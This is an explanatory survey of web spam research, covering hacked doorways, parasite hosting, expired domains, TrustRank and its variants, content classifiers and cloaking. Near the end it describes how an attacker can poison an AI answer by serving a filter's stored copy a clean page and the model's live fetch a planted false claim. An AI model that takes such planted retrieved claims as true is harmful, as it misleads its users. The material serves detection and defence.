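A spammer can use a doorway, a page that ranks in search results and sends visitors to another page. The search engine evaluates the doorway's domain, so the destination needs no reputation of its own and can change at any time. A hacked site makes a particularly good doorway because it already has age, links and a clean record that the spammer didn't have to buy.

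In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) tracked a network of hacked sites for nine months. They asked about 40 site owners for the attacker's code before one sent it. The code showed different pages to different visitors, a practice called cloaking. Google's crawler got a page full of text and pictures on a popular topic, along with links to other hacked sites. People who arrived from a Google search were sent to a scam, such as fake antivirus software. Everyone else, including the owner, saw the original page. An AI tool that answered from the crawler's copy would be using text that a person who checked the link might never see.

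The network averaged only 695 active sites, while email spammers of the time used tens or hundreds of thousands of hacked computers. It could still push its pages up the results for thousands of search terms within 24 hours. From April to June 2011, it appears to have been the largest source of poisoned Google results for trending searches.

The network could stay small because it rarely lost a site. The researchers saw only 1,497 sites over the nine months. More than half of the sites that left the network had been in it for over two months, and another 549 were still hacked at the end. When the team warned nearly 70 owners, only seven removed the code. Some owners couldn't remove it or didn't want to, and many others had probably never noticed anything wrong.

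The evidence was in the pages that the crawler saw, which combined unrelated popular searches, such as "herman cain" (a US politician) and "cantaloupe", that almost never appear together on a legitimate page. These pages also linked to other hacked sites that they had no other connection to. A search engine could have ignored the hacked pages and kept the rest of each site.

The operator's worst setback was the collapse of the fake-antivirus business. The operator still had the hacked sites but now sent their visitors to less lucrative scams, and the network never returned to its earlier level of activity.

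### Publishing on somebody else's reputable site

Parasite hosting can cost nothing, since many respected sites let anyone open an account or post a comment. Domain reputation doesn't stop it because the host site is legitimate and has earned its good score. The fake profiles that Van Goethem and colleagues bought for $6 included some on university and government sites.

Du and colleagues found that spammers could also place content on reputable sites without an account. Some popular sites repeat a visitor's search words on the results page, even when nothing matches. Spider pools linked to such pages with an advertisement as the search words, and crawlers then indexed the advertisement under the site's domain. The team collected 7.2 million of these addresses on sites, including Amazon and eBay, that nobody had hacked. In one test, an advertisement for forged exam certificates on an Amazon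 page appeared first in Google's results.

The spammers used many reputable domain names, but customers still needed a way to reach the seller. Many of the advertisements therefore gave a contact number for QQ, a Chinese messaging service, often with letters or dashes inserted to hide it from filters. After removing these characters from about three million messages, the researchers found that just 23 numbers accounted for 2.4 million of the messages.

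Government domains attract spammers for the same reason. *Widespread gov.br Subdomain Abuse* (2025) describes more than 630,000 spam addresses on subdomains of the Brazilian government's domain. The investigation began with a server full of page templates and scripts for mass-producing them.

Spammers who publish on other people's sites now also write for AI systems. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network that publishes paid recommendations on three Chinese platforms through accounts that pose as experts or news outlets. They linked 466,357 promotional articles to 1,985 accounts. The domain doesn't help identify these articles because the same platforms host millions of ordinary writers, and each article looks unremarkable.

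The researchers looked instead for accounts that promoted several clients, shared titles with other accounts, or posted about the same client within a day of at least two other accounts. A person who read a sample of accounts without knowing the results agreed with 92% of those the method had flagged. Spammers can easily open accounts, but making hundreds of them look unrelated takes much more work.

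### What happens when a shop loses its domain?

Sellers of counterfeit luxury goods combined several of these routes. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) followed 52 campaigns through eight months of Google results for 16 groups of products, including Louis Vuitton bags and Nike shoes. They found 27,008 doorways leading to 7,484 shops. A single campaign could promote more than 90 shops. At the time, seven of the ten results for "cheap louis vuitton" led to counterfeits.

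Google could demote a doorway or remove it from the index, which cut off its visitors but didn't affect the shop's domain, so the campaign could send people to the same shop through other doorways. Google also put a warning on search results for hacked sites, but usually only on the result for the home page, and the redirecting page was often deeper in the site. People could still click through a result that had the warning.

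Brand owners could ask a court to seize the shop's domain. A seizure closes the shop at that address but costs 50 to 100 times as much as a new domain, or $500 to $1,000 if a domain costs $10. A counterfeit bag that cost as little as $20 to make sold for about $250, so the margin on one sale could pay for 23 replacement domains. The cost *c* in the break-even condition was therefore small enough for a shop to recover from its first customer.

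The shops were also faster than the brand owners. An owner had to find a site, file a claim, and wait days or weeks for a judge to take up the case. To spread the legal costs, owners usually combined hundreds or thousands of domains into one case, which probably gave the shops more time to trade. A new domain took minutes to register and could rank within 24 hours. Wang and colleagues concluded that the existing measures had done little to stop the trade.

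Brand owners usually seized the shops rather than the doorways that led to them, partly because a brand owner who seized a hacked site could be liable to the site's innocent owner. The doorways could then send visitors to the shop's next address. In the network that *Juice* describes, every hacked site got its redirect destination from a central server, so the operator could redirect visitors from all of them with one change.

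### What stays the same after a move?

Suppose the weedkiller company now moves its blocked reviews to the expired domain of a gardening club.

| Feature | The blocked domain | The club's old domain |
|---|---|---|
| Name | On the blocklist | Not on the blocklist |
| Registration | A new name, bought in a batch | A new owner, but a name with years of history |
| Incoming links | A few from the company's other sites | Links that gardeners made to the club |
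| Text and design | Fake reviews in a standard template | The same reviews, perhaps reworded |
| Hosting | The company's usual provider | Often the same provider |
| Product | The company's weedkiller | The company's weedkiller |

Domain reputation depends mostly on a site's name, registration history and incoming links, all of which change as soon as the company buys the domain. The move can therefore turn a bad score into a good one without any change to the reviews.

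Changing the text takes more effort, but software automates most of the work. The *Juice* operator automatically rearranged sentences and inverted pictures so that search engines wouldn't recognise the copies. Becchetti and colleagues point out that a spammer can also copy an entire honest site and change only a few links, which leaves little suspicious text to detect.

Operators often reuse the same hosting and accounts because managing hundreds of separate ones is tedious. The spider-pool domains used more than 28,000 IP addresses, but about 88% of them were on just ten networks. Ten email addresses appeared in the registrations of 52% of the domains with readable records. The operators of private blog networks were more careful and hid the owner's details for more than half of their sites, but Van Goethem and colleagues still found 103 of the sites on one company's servers, spread across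 50 IP addresses. None of this proves common ownership by itself, since legitimate sites use the same hosting companies.

Spammers have the most difficulty changing what they want people to do. They can move a fake review to any domain, but it is worthless unless it recommends the company's weedkiller. A counterfeit shop needs a way to take payment, and the source code of the shops in *Search + Seizure* contained identifiers for their payment accounts. A shop that changed its name but kept its account would be easy to recognise. Tang and colleagues used the same weakness to find more accounts in the network by searching for clients' names.

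However, the company that benefits from spam did not necessarily pay for it. Google has penalised sites for buying links, and Van Goethem and colleagues note that this lets a company harm a competitor by buying bad links that point to the competitor's site. Blocking every product that suspicious pages recommend would have the same flaw, because a rival could get the weedkiller removed from search results by praising it on a few hundred $0.99 domains.

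## How does trust spread along links, and how was it gamed?

A gardening club's old domain is worth buying because search engines treat gardeners' links to it as recommendations. Google built its early ranking on PageRank, which scores each page by the links pointing to it. TrustRank, a later variant, counts only links that trace back to sites a person has checked.

### How PageRank scores a page

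Imagine someone who surfs the web at random. At each page, the surfer usually follows one of the links but sometimes jumps to any page on the web. A page's PageRank is roughly the share of time the surfer spends there. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write it as

*r*(*p*) = α Σ *r*(*q*)/ω(*q*) + (1 − α)/*N*.

Here *r*(*p*) is the score of page *p*, the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and ω(*q*) is the number of links on *q*. *N* is the number of pages on the web, and α is the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping, usually set at 0.85. A page therefore divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and the most valuable link comes from a high-scoring page with few other links. The scores depend on one another, so a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

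The last term, (1 − α)/*N*, gives every page a small score even if nobody links to it. Spammers exploited this with link farms. Suppose the weedkiller company makes 1,000 pages whose only link goes to its page of fake reviews. Each passes on 85% of its score, so the review page ends up with 851 times the score of a page nobody links to. If the review page also links back to all 1,000, they return part of the score it passes to them, and its score rises to about 3,070 times that of a page nobody links to.

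Link farms raised pages' rankings in real web data. *Link Analysis for Web Spam Detection* (Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues, 2007) cites an earlier PageRank calculation on 100 million pages in which 11 of the top 20 addresses were pornographic. All 11 appeared to have reached the top 20 through the same form of link manipulation.

### Restarting from approved sites

TrustRank takes the free score away from every page except a few "seeds" that a person has approved. The surfer still follows links, but every jump now leads to a seed. The formula is

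*t* = α*Tt* + (1 − α)*d*.

*t* lists every page's trust score. *T* is a table of the web's links, in which the entry in row *p*, column *q* is 1/ω(*q*) if *q* links to *p* and 0 otherwise, so *Tt* adds up the shares of trust that reach each page. α is the same as before. *d* lists the starting scores. With four seeds, each seed has ¼ in *d* and every other page has 0. If *d* gave every page 1/*N* instead, the result would be ordinary PageRank.

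The algorithm runs in four steps:

1. It ranks candidate seeds by how much of the web their links lead to, using PageRank with every link reversed ("inverse PageRank").
2. An expert examines as many of the top candidates as time allows and judges each one good or bad.
3. The good ones share the starting score equally. The bad ones get nothing.
4. The computer applies the formula repeatedly, and trust spreads from the seeds to the pages they link to, then to the pages those link to, and so on.

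Each link multiplies trust by α, so with α at 0.85, at most 85% remains after one link and 61% after three. A page also divides the trust it passes on among its outgoing links. Gyöngyi and colleagues reasoned that people who put hundreds of links on a page probably choose each one less carefully. A page with ten links passes 8.5% of its trust along each, and a page with a thousand passes 0.085%.

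Under TrustRank, the company's 1,000 pages no longer get a free score, so without a link from outside they have no trust, however they link to one another. If a trusted site links to the review page, the farm can recirculate that trust and multiply it by about 3.6, but one extra page does this as well as a thousand. A spammer therefore needs links from trusted sites rather than more pages.

### A web of seven pages

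Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a web of seven pages, in which pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are bad. Page 1 links to 2, page 2 to 3 and 4, and page 3 back to 2. Page 4 links to 5, which is the only link from a good page to a bad one. Page 5 links to 6 and 7, and page 6 links to 3.

Inverse PageRank ranks pages 2, 4 and 5 as the best candidates. The expert approves 2 and 4 but rejects 5, so 2 and 4 each start with a trust score of ½. The table compares the resulting trust scores with ordinary PageRank on the same links.

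| Page | Links arriving from | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | None | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 (good, seed) | 1, 3 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 3 (good) | 2, 6 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 4 (good, seed) | 2 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 5 (bad) | 4 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 6 (bad) | 5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 7 (bad) | 5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Page 1 is good and links to another good page, but it gets no trust because no page links to it. Trust flows only in the direction of the links. Page 3 gets 0.12, slightly less than bad page 5.

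Page 5 scores so high because page 4 links only to it and passes on the full 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.13, while page 2 divides its trust between two pages. Page 5 then passes some of its undeserved trust to the other two bad pages. In this example, TrustRank does worse than ordinary PageRank, which ranks page 5 below page 3.

The expert had already examined and rejected page 5, but in *d* a rejected page has the same 0 as an unexamined one. A search engine would presumably remove page 5 by hand, though pages 6 and 7 would be harder to find.

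One bad link matters a lot in a web with eight links, so the example can't show how often such errors occur.

### The AltaVista experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues used all the pages that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They grouped these several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites, roughly one per host, and scored sites instead of pages. Gyöngyi acted as the expert, after learning from search-company staff how they recognised spam. The team acknowledged that this risked bias, but couldn't find an experienced outsider with weeks to spare.

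Choosing seeds took more work than in the seven-page example. Many of the sites with the highest inverse PageRank were spam, because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites compiled by volunteers. A copy links to good sites on every subject, so it looks like an ideal seed. The team took the top 25,000 candidates and kept only the 7,900 or so that appeared in a major web directory. Gyöngyi examined the first 1,250 and approved 178. Each had to be free of spam and controlled by an identifiable organisation, such as a university or a company, because the team thought a site with such an owner was less likely to deteriorate.

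To draw a separate sample for the test, the team sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 levels, each holding 5% of the total score. The top level contained 86 sites and the bottom one five million. Gyöngyi then judged 50 random sites from each level, which brought the number examined by hand to over 2,000. Of the 1,000 sites in the sample, 613 were good, 135 were spam and 252 were unusable. Most of the unusable sites were dead, empty or duplicates, but 22 hosted so many people's personal pages that they could not be judged as a whole.

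The team also sorted the sites into TrustRank levels, each with as many sites as the corresponding PageRank level. The top five TrustRank levels contained virtually no spam, whereas spam made up almost 20% of the second PageRank level and 50% of PageRank levels 9 and 10. Under TrustRank, spam sites from the second PageRank level fell by seven levels on average, while most good sites stayed at about the same level.

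TrustRank was much less useful lower in the ranking. A search engine that kept only the top ten trust levels would have lost 45% of the good sites in the sample and still kept about 40% of the spam. The sites it kept would have been 86% good, compared with 82% in the whole sample. TrustRank was good at keeping spam out of the highest positions, but it would have been a poor way to decide which sites to index.

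It also couldn't tell spam from legitimate sites when they had no incoming links. About 13.2 million sites, more than a third of the total, had none, and all of them got a trust score of zero.

### Seeds that favour large communities

A set of 178 seeds cannot represent every subject on the web. Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, show that the balance of subjects among the seeds affects the scores. If there are *m* seeds and *mᵢ* of them belong to topic *i*, then

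*t* = Σ (*mᵢ*/*m*) *tᵢ*,

where *tᵢ* is the list of trust scores that topic *i*'s seeds would produce alone. If 900 seeds are about sport and 100 are about gardening, sport gets 90% of the weight. A spammer who fools one sports site could then outrank an honest gardening site. Wu and colleagues suspect that spammers prefer popular topics anyway, which would make the bias more harmful.

Topical TrustRank calculates trust scores separately for each topic and adds them with equal weight. To get more seeds, Wu and colleagues used web directories, which list sites under many subjects. They tested the method on about 350,000 Swiss sites, of which a Swiss search company had labelled 3,589 as spam. The seeds were 20,005 sites from a directory with 20 topics.

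| Method | Spam sites in the top ten of 20 levels |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with all refinements | 33 |

The refinements included using finer topics, dropping the least trusted half of each topic's seeds, and giving more weight to seeds with high PageRank. To check whether dividing the seeds by topic mattered, the researchers also divided them at random into 20 groups, ten separate times. These random divisions left between 46 and 74 spam sites in the top ten levels, and dividing by topic left fewer than any of them.

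The improvement was mostly at the top of the ranking. On average, the basic topical version moved labelled spam sites down 1.29 levels, barely more than TrustRank's 1.26. The study measured only what happened to spam, so it doesn't establish that honest sites in small communities fared better, although the theory suggests that they should. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting gives spam in a small community the same boost as its honest neighbours.

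Using a directory also made the seeds less reliable. Wu and colleagues found 95 of the labelled spam sites in the Swiss directory. Editors may have missed the spam or accepted a site for its useful content, and a spammer may have bought a listed domain after it expired. Checking by hand is practical for 178 seeds but not for 20,000.

Even a very large set of seeds reached only a small part of the web. A second test used 194,000 pages from the Open Directory as seeds, but about 80% of the 65 million pages in the test got no trust.

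### Working backward from spam

If good pages rarely link to bad ones, then a page that links to spam is probably spam itself. *Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Davison, Najork and Converse, 2006), a collection of workshop papers, includes a method based on this idea, Anti-Trust Rank, by Vijay Krishnan and Rashmi Raj. It runs the same calculation as TrustRank, but with every link reversed and known spam pages as the seeds, so distrust spreads to the pages that link to them.

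Krishnan and Raj tested Anti-Trust Rank on 18.5 million pages from a 2002 crawl of British sites, with 40 spam pages as seeds. They compared the pages it rated least trustworthy with those that TrustRank, also given 40 seeds, rated least trustworthy. Anti-Trust Rank's lists contained a higher proportion of spam at every length they tried. The spam pages it found also had more than six times the average PageRank of those TrustRank found, so they were more likely to appear in search results. Using more seeds improved the results further.

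The test probably exaggerates this advantage, for two reasons. First, the researchers had no hand-labelled sample, so they counted a page as spam if its address contained a word such as "viagra" or "casino". They chose the spam seeds from the same list, which favoured finding more spam of the kind they had started with. Second, TrustRank had 40 seeds and so probably gave no trust to a huge number of pages. Its list of the least trusted pages would then be little better than a random selection from them.

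Distrust can also spread to the victims of spam. In the seven-page web, suppose the search engine starts from the expert's rejection of page 5 and spreads distrust backward along links, again with α at 0.85. Page 5 gets a distrust score of 0.17, but good pages 4 and 2 get 0.15 each. Bad page 6 gets only 0.03, and bad page 7 gets none because it doesn't link to anything. A newspaper whose comment section is full of spam links would be in the same position as page 4.

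Spam mass is a way of finding pages whose popularity comes mainly from spam. *Link Spam Detection Based on Mass Estimation* (Gyöngyi, Berkhin and colleagues, 2006) introduced it. The relative spam mass of page *p* is

*m*(*p*) = (*r*(*p*) − *r*′(*p*))/*r*(*p*),

where *r*(*p*) is the page's PageRank and *r*′(*p*) is the part of it that comes from good pages. A page with a PageRank of 100, of which good pages supply 5, has a relative spam mass of 0.95. Nobody can list every good page, so the researchers estimated *r*′ from a large set of known ones. On Yahoo!'s map of links between hosts, the method identified tens of thousands of cases of heavy link spamming.

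Comparing a page's trust with its PageRank is more informative than looking at a low trust score alone. An obscure gardening blog has little of either, which is unremarkable. If a page has high PageRank but almost no support from good pages, a link farm is a likely explanation, though the page may instead be popular in a community that the known good pages don't cover.

### Do good pages link to bad ones?

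All these methods except PageRank assume that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which Gyöngyi and colleagues call "approximate isolation". The top TrustRank levels contained almost no spam, which suggests that this was true in 2003 around carefully chosen seeds. But the experiment didn't test the assumption directly, because Gyöngyi and colleagues classed a site as reputable only if it had few or no links to spam. We therefore can't tell from the results how often otherwise respectable sites have many such links.

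The spammers of 2003 also had no particular reason to seek trust from these seeds. Once a search engine rewards links from trusted sites, spammers have a reason to get them, and they can do so in several ways without persuading anyone that a spam page is good.

The easiest way for a spammer to get a link from a good site is through an unmoderated message board. The spammer posts a friendly message containing the link, which then appears on the site although nobody there chose it. Dividing a page's trust among its links gives some protection, because a page with hundreds of posted links passes little trust through each, but it gives less on a quiet board where the spammer's link is one of three.

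A honey pot is a useful resource that someone builds to attract links, such as a copy of the documentation for the Unix operating system. Programmers link to it because the documentation is helpful, and hidden links on the same pages pass the trust it gains to spam. The programmers recommended the documentation honestly and accurately, but a link-based score can't confine their trust to the documentation. The weedkiller company could do the same with a good guide to identifying weeds.

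Spammers can also buy links. In 1998, PageRank's inventors described versions of the algorithm that restart from chosen pages, as TrustRank later did. They thought these versions would be "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". They expected that, at worst, people would buy links on important sites, and that the cost would keep this under control. But Van Goethem and colleagues later bought links from private blog networks and found them cheap.

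Link farms can use these methods to get the outside trust they lack, and Becchetti and colleagues note that farm owners also buy advertising on honest sites. Expired domains are an especially hard case for the isolation assumption because people linked to a good site that later became a bad one. A search engine could ignore links older than the current owner's registration.

Some links don't reflect anyone's opinion of the site they point to. In the AltaVista sample, 13 sites had high PageRank only because banner advertisements linked to them automatically. Another 37 belonged to internet organisations and companies, and most of the links to them were automatic notices such as the name of a hosting provider. Gyöngyi and colleagues counted all 50 sites as good, but the links to them provide little evidence of trust.

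### No trust yet, or known to be bad?

A trust score of zero can belong to a week-old honest blog, an established site in a community without seeds, a link farm, or a site that an expert has examined and rejected. A defender who treats zero as proof of spam would punish the first two because no trusted site links to them.

Gyöngyi and colleagues' simple baseline scheme kept these cases apart by scoring approved sites 1, rejected sites 0 and all others ½, "to signal our lack of information". It couldn't rank the unexamined sites. TrustRank can rank many of them, but it doesn't distinguish unexamined sites from rejected ones.

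A defender can distinguish unknown sites from bad ones by storing separate scores for trust and distrust. A site with neither is unknown and could rank low until there is more evidence, much like the newcomers who "pay their dues" in Friedman and Resnick's model. A site with high distrust and no trust is a better candidate for removal. A site with plenty of both may be a respectable site that spammers have used. Someone should look at it before blocking it, since the problem may be a few posted links.

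Gyöngyi and colleagues weren't worried about confusing good and bad sites that had no incoming links, because search engines ranked them all low anyway. That is reasonable when a search has plenty of well-linked results. In a data void, however, the only pages on the subject may be ones that nobody links to. If a system has to answer from those pages, trust scores can't help it tell an honest page from a planted one.

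## How well did content analysis detect web spam?

Content analysis works even on a page that nobody links to, because it needs only the page itself. In the early 2000s it caught a large share of web spam, mainly because spammers used crude software to write their pages. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, by Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, showed that some kinds of machine-generated pages had statistical properties far outside the normal range.

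### What gave machine-made pages away

Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, looked for such oddities in the text. They randomly sampled 17,168 English pages from 105 million pages that Microsoft's search engine had crawled in August 2004. They inspected every sampled page and labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam. Then they measured features that common spamming tricks would affect.

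| Feature | Trick it could reveal | What the sample showed |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | Adding popular search terms so that the page matches more searches | Longer pages were spam more often, but at almost every length most pages were legitimate |
| Words in the title | Adding search terms where some search engines gave them extra weight | Most pages with at least 24 words in the title were spam, but only 1.2% of pages had such long titles |
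| Average word length | Joining words, as in "freemp3", to match searches typed without spaces | Half of the pages with an average of eight letters were spam, and so was every page with an average of ten |
| Compressibility | Repeating the same text many times | 70% of the pages that compressed to a quarter of their size or less were spam |
| Share of very common words | Picking words at random from a dictionary | Pages with few common words were spam more often |

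Compressibility works as a test because a compression program stores repeated text only once and then refers back to it. A typical page shrank to about half its size, so a page that shrank to a quarter contained an unusual amount of repetition.

The test for common words catches software that picks words evenly from a dictionary, because the result has too few words like "the" and "of". A spammer can fix this by picking words at their natural frequencies, but the words will still be in an unnatural order. Ntoulas and colleagues therefore also measured how common each run of three consecutive words was in the whole collection. If a page has *k* overlapping runs, and *P*ᵢ is the share of all runs in the collection that match the page's *i*-th run, the page's score is

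*L* = −(1/*k*) Σ log *P*ᵢ.

A high score means the page contains many rare word sequences. Spam was more common at both ends of the scale. Random text probably accounted for the high scores and repetitive text for the low ones.

### How much spam did the features catch together?

The best single feature, compressibility, identified only 660 of the spam pages (28%). Ntoulas and colleagues therefore combined the features in a decision tree, which classifies a page through a series of tests such as "does the score exceed 13.73?" They trained it on nine-tenths of the pages, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every page. A single tree found 1,940 spam pages. They got the best results by combining the votes of ten trees, training each new tree with more weight on the pages that earlier ones had misclassified.

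| | Flagged as spam | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam pages | 2,037 | 327 | 2,364 |
| Legitimate pages | 199 | 14,605 | 14,804 |

The classifier mislabeled 526 pages, missing 327 spam pages and flagging 199 legitimate ones. It found 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages, a recall of 86.2%. Of the 2,236 pages it flagged, 2,037 were spam, a precision of 91.1%. It wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages, a false-positive rate of about 1.3%.

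As with PREDATOR, precision depends on how common the target is. If only 1% of pages were spam and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 39%.

Even an imperfect spam classifier can improve search results. Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010), in *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, used a simple classifier to score every page in a billion-page crawl, which took 48 hours on an ordinary personal computer. They then used the scores to filter the results that research teams had submitted to a 2009 search evaluation. Filtering substantially improved nearly all the submissions and moved some classical search methods from among the worst to among the best.

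### Text and links on the same websites

A classifier can also ignore the text and use only links. Becchetti and colleagues tested this on UK2002, a collection of 18.5 million pages from British sites. They expected a page in a link farm to have many supporters one or two links away but fewer than normal farther out. To detect this pattern, they calculated a "Truncated PageRank", which leaves out the score a page receives from its nearest supporters. Using this with other link measures, they detected 76.9% to 78.0% of the spam hosts, with false-positive rates of 1.6% to 2.5%.

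This result looks slightly worse than the text classifier's, but the two tests used different pages. *Know your Neighbors* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) compared text and links on the same hosts, using WEBSPAM-UK2006, a newer British collection of 77.9 million pages from about 11,400 hosts. Its classifier used 140 link features, including TrustRank scores, and 96 text features, most of them based on those of Ntoulas and colleagues.

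| Evidence | Spam hosts found | Legitimate hosts wrongly flagged | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 79.4% | 9.0% | 0.659 |
| Text only | 64.9% | 3.7% | 0.683 |
| Both | 78.7% | 5.7% | 0.723 |

The F-measure combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only if both are high. The classifier that used both link and text features had the highest F-measure. Adding text features to the link features removed more than a third of the false positives and kept almost all of the detections.

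It is harder to say whether links or text worked better alone. The link classifier caught more spam than the text classifier but also flagged more legitimate hosts, and a classifier can usually catch more spam by flagging more hosts. Becchetti and colleagues separately tested a link-only classifier on the same collection. Its false-positive rate was 3.7%, the same as the text classifier's, and it found 58.5% of the spam hosts, compared with 64.9% for the text classifier. The two studies used somewhat different labels, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that links were the stronger evidence.

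Castillo and colleagues got a larger improvement by using the tendency of spam hosts to link to one another. They ran the combined classifier once, averaged its predictions for each host's neighbours, and gave it that average as an extra feature. After two rounds, it detected 88.4% of the spam hosts with a false-positive rate of 6.3%.

Later work suggested that text was even more useful. *The Classification Power of Web Features* (Erdélyi, Benczúr and colleagues, 2014) tested classifiers on a 2007 collection of British sites. It measured them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen spam host gets a higher spam score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. The best earlier result on that collection was 0.85. With better learning methods, a small set of features that required little computation and didn't use links reached 0.893, and the best result with any features was 0.9. But in a separate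 contest on French and German sites, the best entry used only link features.

### Why do scores change so much between collections?

Ntoulas and colleagues got an F-measure of 0.877 on their own sample. Castillo and colleagues later used essentially the same text features and learning method on WEBSPAM-UK2006 and got 0.683. Average word length separated spam from legitimate pages well in the older sample, but its distribution was almost identical for both in the newer collection.

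The link-only method also performed worse on the later collection. Becchetti and colleagues' full set of link features detected 80.5% of the spam hosts in UK2002, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%, but only 58.5% in the 2006 collection, with a false-positive rate of 3.7%.

Part of the explanation is how people chose and labelled the examples. One researcher labelled the UK2002 hosts in about three days, counted only link-based spam, and searched for it under host names containing words such as "casino" and "cheap". For the 2006 collection, more than 20 volunteers labelled randomly chosen hosts and counted most known kinds of spam. A link-only classifier should do better on a test where all the spam uses links. Castillo and colleagues also thought the newer spam looked more like legitimate content.

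Scores from different collections therefore can't be compared to decide whether text or links work better. Even within a collection, the labels are partly a matter of opinion. *SIGGIR Web Spam Research 2006* (2007), a blog post, quotes the creators of the 2006 collection as saying that their volunteers agreed only about 75% to 80% of the time. The tests left out borderline hosts, so the classifiers would probably do worse on the full range of websites.

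### Is text easier to fake than links?

Becchetti and colleagues argued that content analysis is less resilient than link analysis when spammers change tactics. A spammer can easily copy an honest site, and the copy will contain little suspicious text, whereas a link farm's operator has to create, maintain and reorganise many pages, possibly on several domains.

They also acknowledged that some spam looks statistically normal in the link graph, the map of which sites link to which. A spammer can build a link farm that matches the link patterns of legitimate sites. A classifier that uses only links would miss it, but the text might reveal that it is spam. They concluded that defenders should use both kinds of evidence.

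Between the older and newer collections, the F-measure for links fell from 0.879 to 0.659, about as much as it did for text, so the tests don't show that link evidence lasts longer than text evidence. The change in labels may explain either drop. The argument about cost is plausible, but spammers can avoid the cost of running a link farm by buying links from private blog networks.

Copying does leave evidence if a defender compares pages with one another. *Adversarial web search*, a survey of the field, describes how Fetterly and colleagues searched for pages that spammers had stitched together from other people's phrases. They broke each page into overlapping runs of five words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of runs on two pages, the pages' similarity is

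*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*|/|*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs on either page. Comparing full sets for millions of pages would take too long, so the team reduced each page to 84 numerical fingerprints that give a good estimate. Pages with an unusually high share of borrowed phrases were more likely to be spam than not. But shared phrases alone were weak evidence, because about a third of all pages had more phrases in common with other pages than phrases of their own, even after the team removed near-duplicates.

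Another method removes the text from each page and compares the remaining HTML. Two pages with nearly the same code probably came from the same template, so a defender who has identified one spam page can look for others by the same operator.

Fluent machine-written text weakens most of these methods. Ntoulas and colleagues warned that spammers could fool some of their features, for example by adding common words to nonsense, but thought fooling all of them would be hard. A spammer with a language model can do this without any special effort. The model produces ordinary words in an ordinary order, with little repetition, so neither compression nor the three-word score should mark its text as spam. The text is also new, so a search for copied phrases would find little. The weedkiller company could have a model write 200 different reviews instead of copying one.

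Detecting that a machine wrote the reviews wouldn't prove they were spam either, because honest businesses use the same tools. In 2004, software-generated text was good evidence of spam because few legitimate sites had a reason to publish it.

This strengthens the argument about cost in one respect, since text has become cheaper while domains and links from established sites still cost money. But the same tools also make a link farm easier to disguise, because each site can have its own plausible articles. The page template and the recommended product are harder to vary, so they remain useful evidence.

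### What if the crawler sees a different page?

All these methods assume that the search engine and the visitor receive the same page. Cloaking, which the *Juice* operator used on hacked sites, breaks that assumption by giving the crawler a different page. The server can recognise a crawler by the name it sends with its request or by its IP address. The weedkiller company could send people its sales page and send the crawler a copied encyclopedia article about weeds, which would pass any test of its text.

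Some cloaking is harmless, such as leaving advertisements out of the crawler's copy of a page or removing from its links the codes that identify individual visitors. Wu and Davison, in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, therefore tried to detect only "semantic" cloaking, in which the difference in meaning between the crawler's copy and the visitor's copy is likely to deceive a search engine's ranking.

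One copy for a crawler and one for a browser aren't enough to detect it, because many honest pages change at every visit. A college's home page might feature a different professor each time. Comparing two copies of each kind shows whether a page changes for everyone or only when the visitor appears to be a crawler. Fetching four copies of every page would be expensive, so Wu and Davison worked in two steps:

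1. They fetched one copy while posing as Google's crawler and one while posing as a browser. A page became a suspect if the crawler's copy had more than a few words that were missing from the browser's.
2. They fetched another copy of each kind for the suspects, and a classifier compared all four using 162 features.

Wu and Davison trained and tested the classifier on 1,285 labelled pages from the results of popular Google searches. Its precision was 93% and its recall was 85%. They then applied both steps to 4.4 million pages listed in the Open Directory. The first step left 364,993 suspect pages (about 8%), and the second flagged 46,806 of them. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that more than 50,000 of the listed pages used semantic cloaking, even though volunteer editors had chosen the sites.

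With only two copies per page, recall on the directory sample rose from 83% to 90%, but precision fell from 91.5% to 77%. A search engine that penalised every flagged page would therefore have hurt many more honest sites.

Wu and Davison sent all their requests from university addresses, so they missed any site that recognised Google's crawler by its IP address. According to *Adversarial web search*, people in the search-optimisation trade believed spammers exchanged lists of crawlers' addresses. The survey also notes that a crawler posing as a browser breaks accepted rules of conduct. One alternative was for a browser toolbar to send a fingerprint of the page the user saw, which the search engine could compare with its own copy.

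A spammer could also send everyone the same page and include a script that redirected people after they arrived. Most search engines didn't run every script because doing so took too much computing power. Spammers often scrambled the code to hide the redirect, but scrambled code was a strong sign of spam.

Cloaking helps less against a content filter when the target is an AI answer, because the model has to read the planted claim. If the filter checks the same copy of the page that the model reads, the text it checks includes the claim. But if the filter checks a stored copy and the model reads a newly fetched one, the attacker can serve a clean page when the stored copy is made and add the false claim only when the model fetches the page.

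## How did search engines respond as each defense was beaten?

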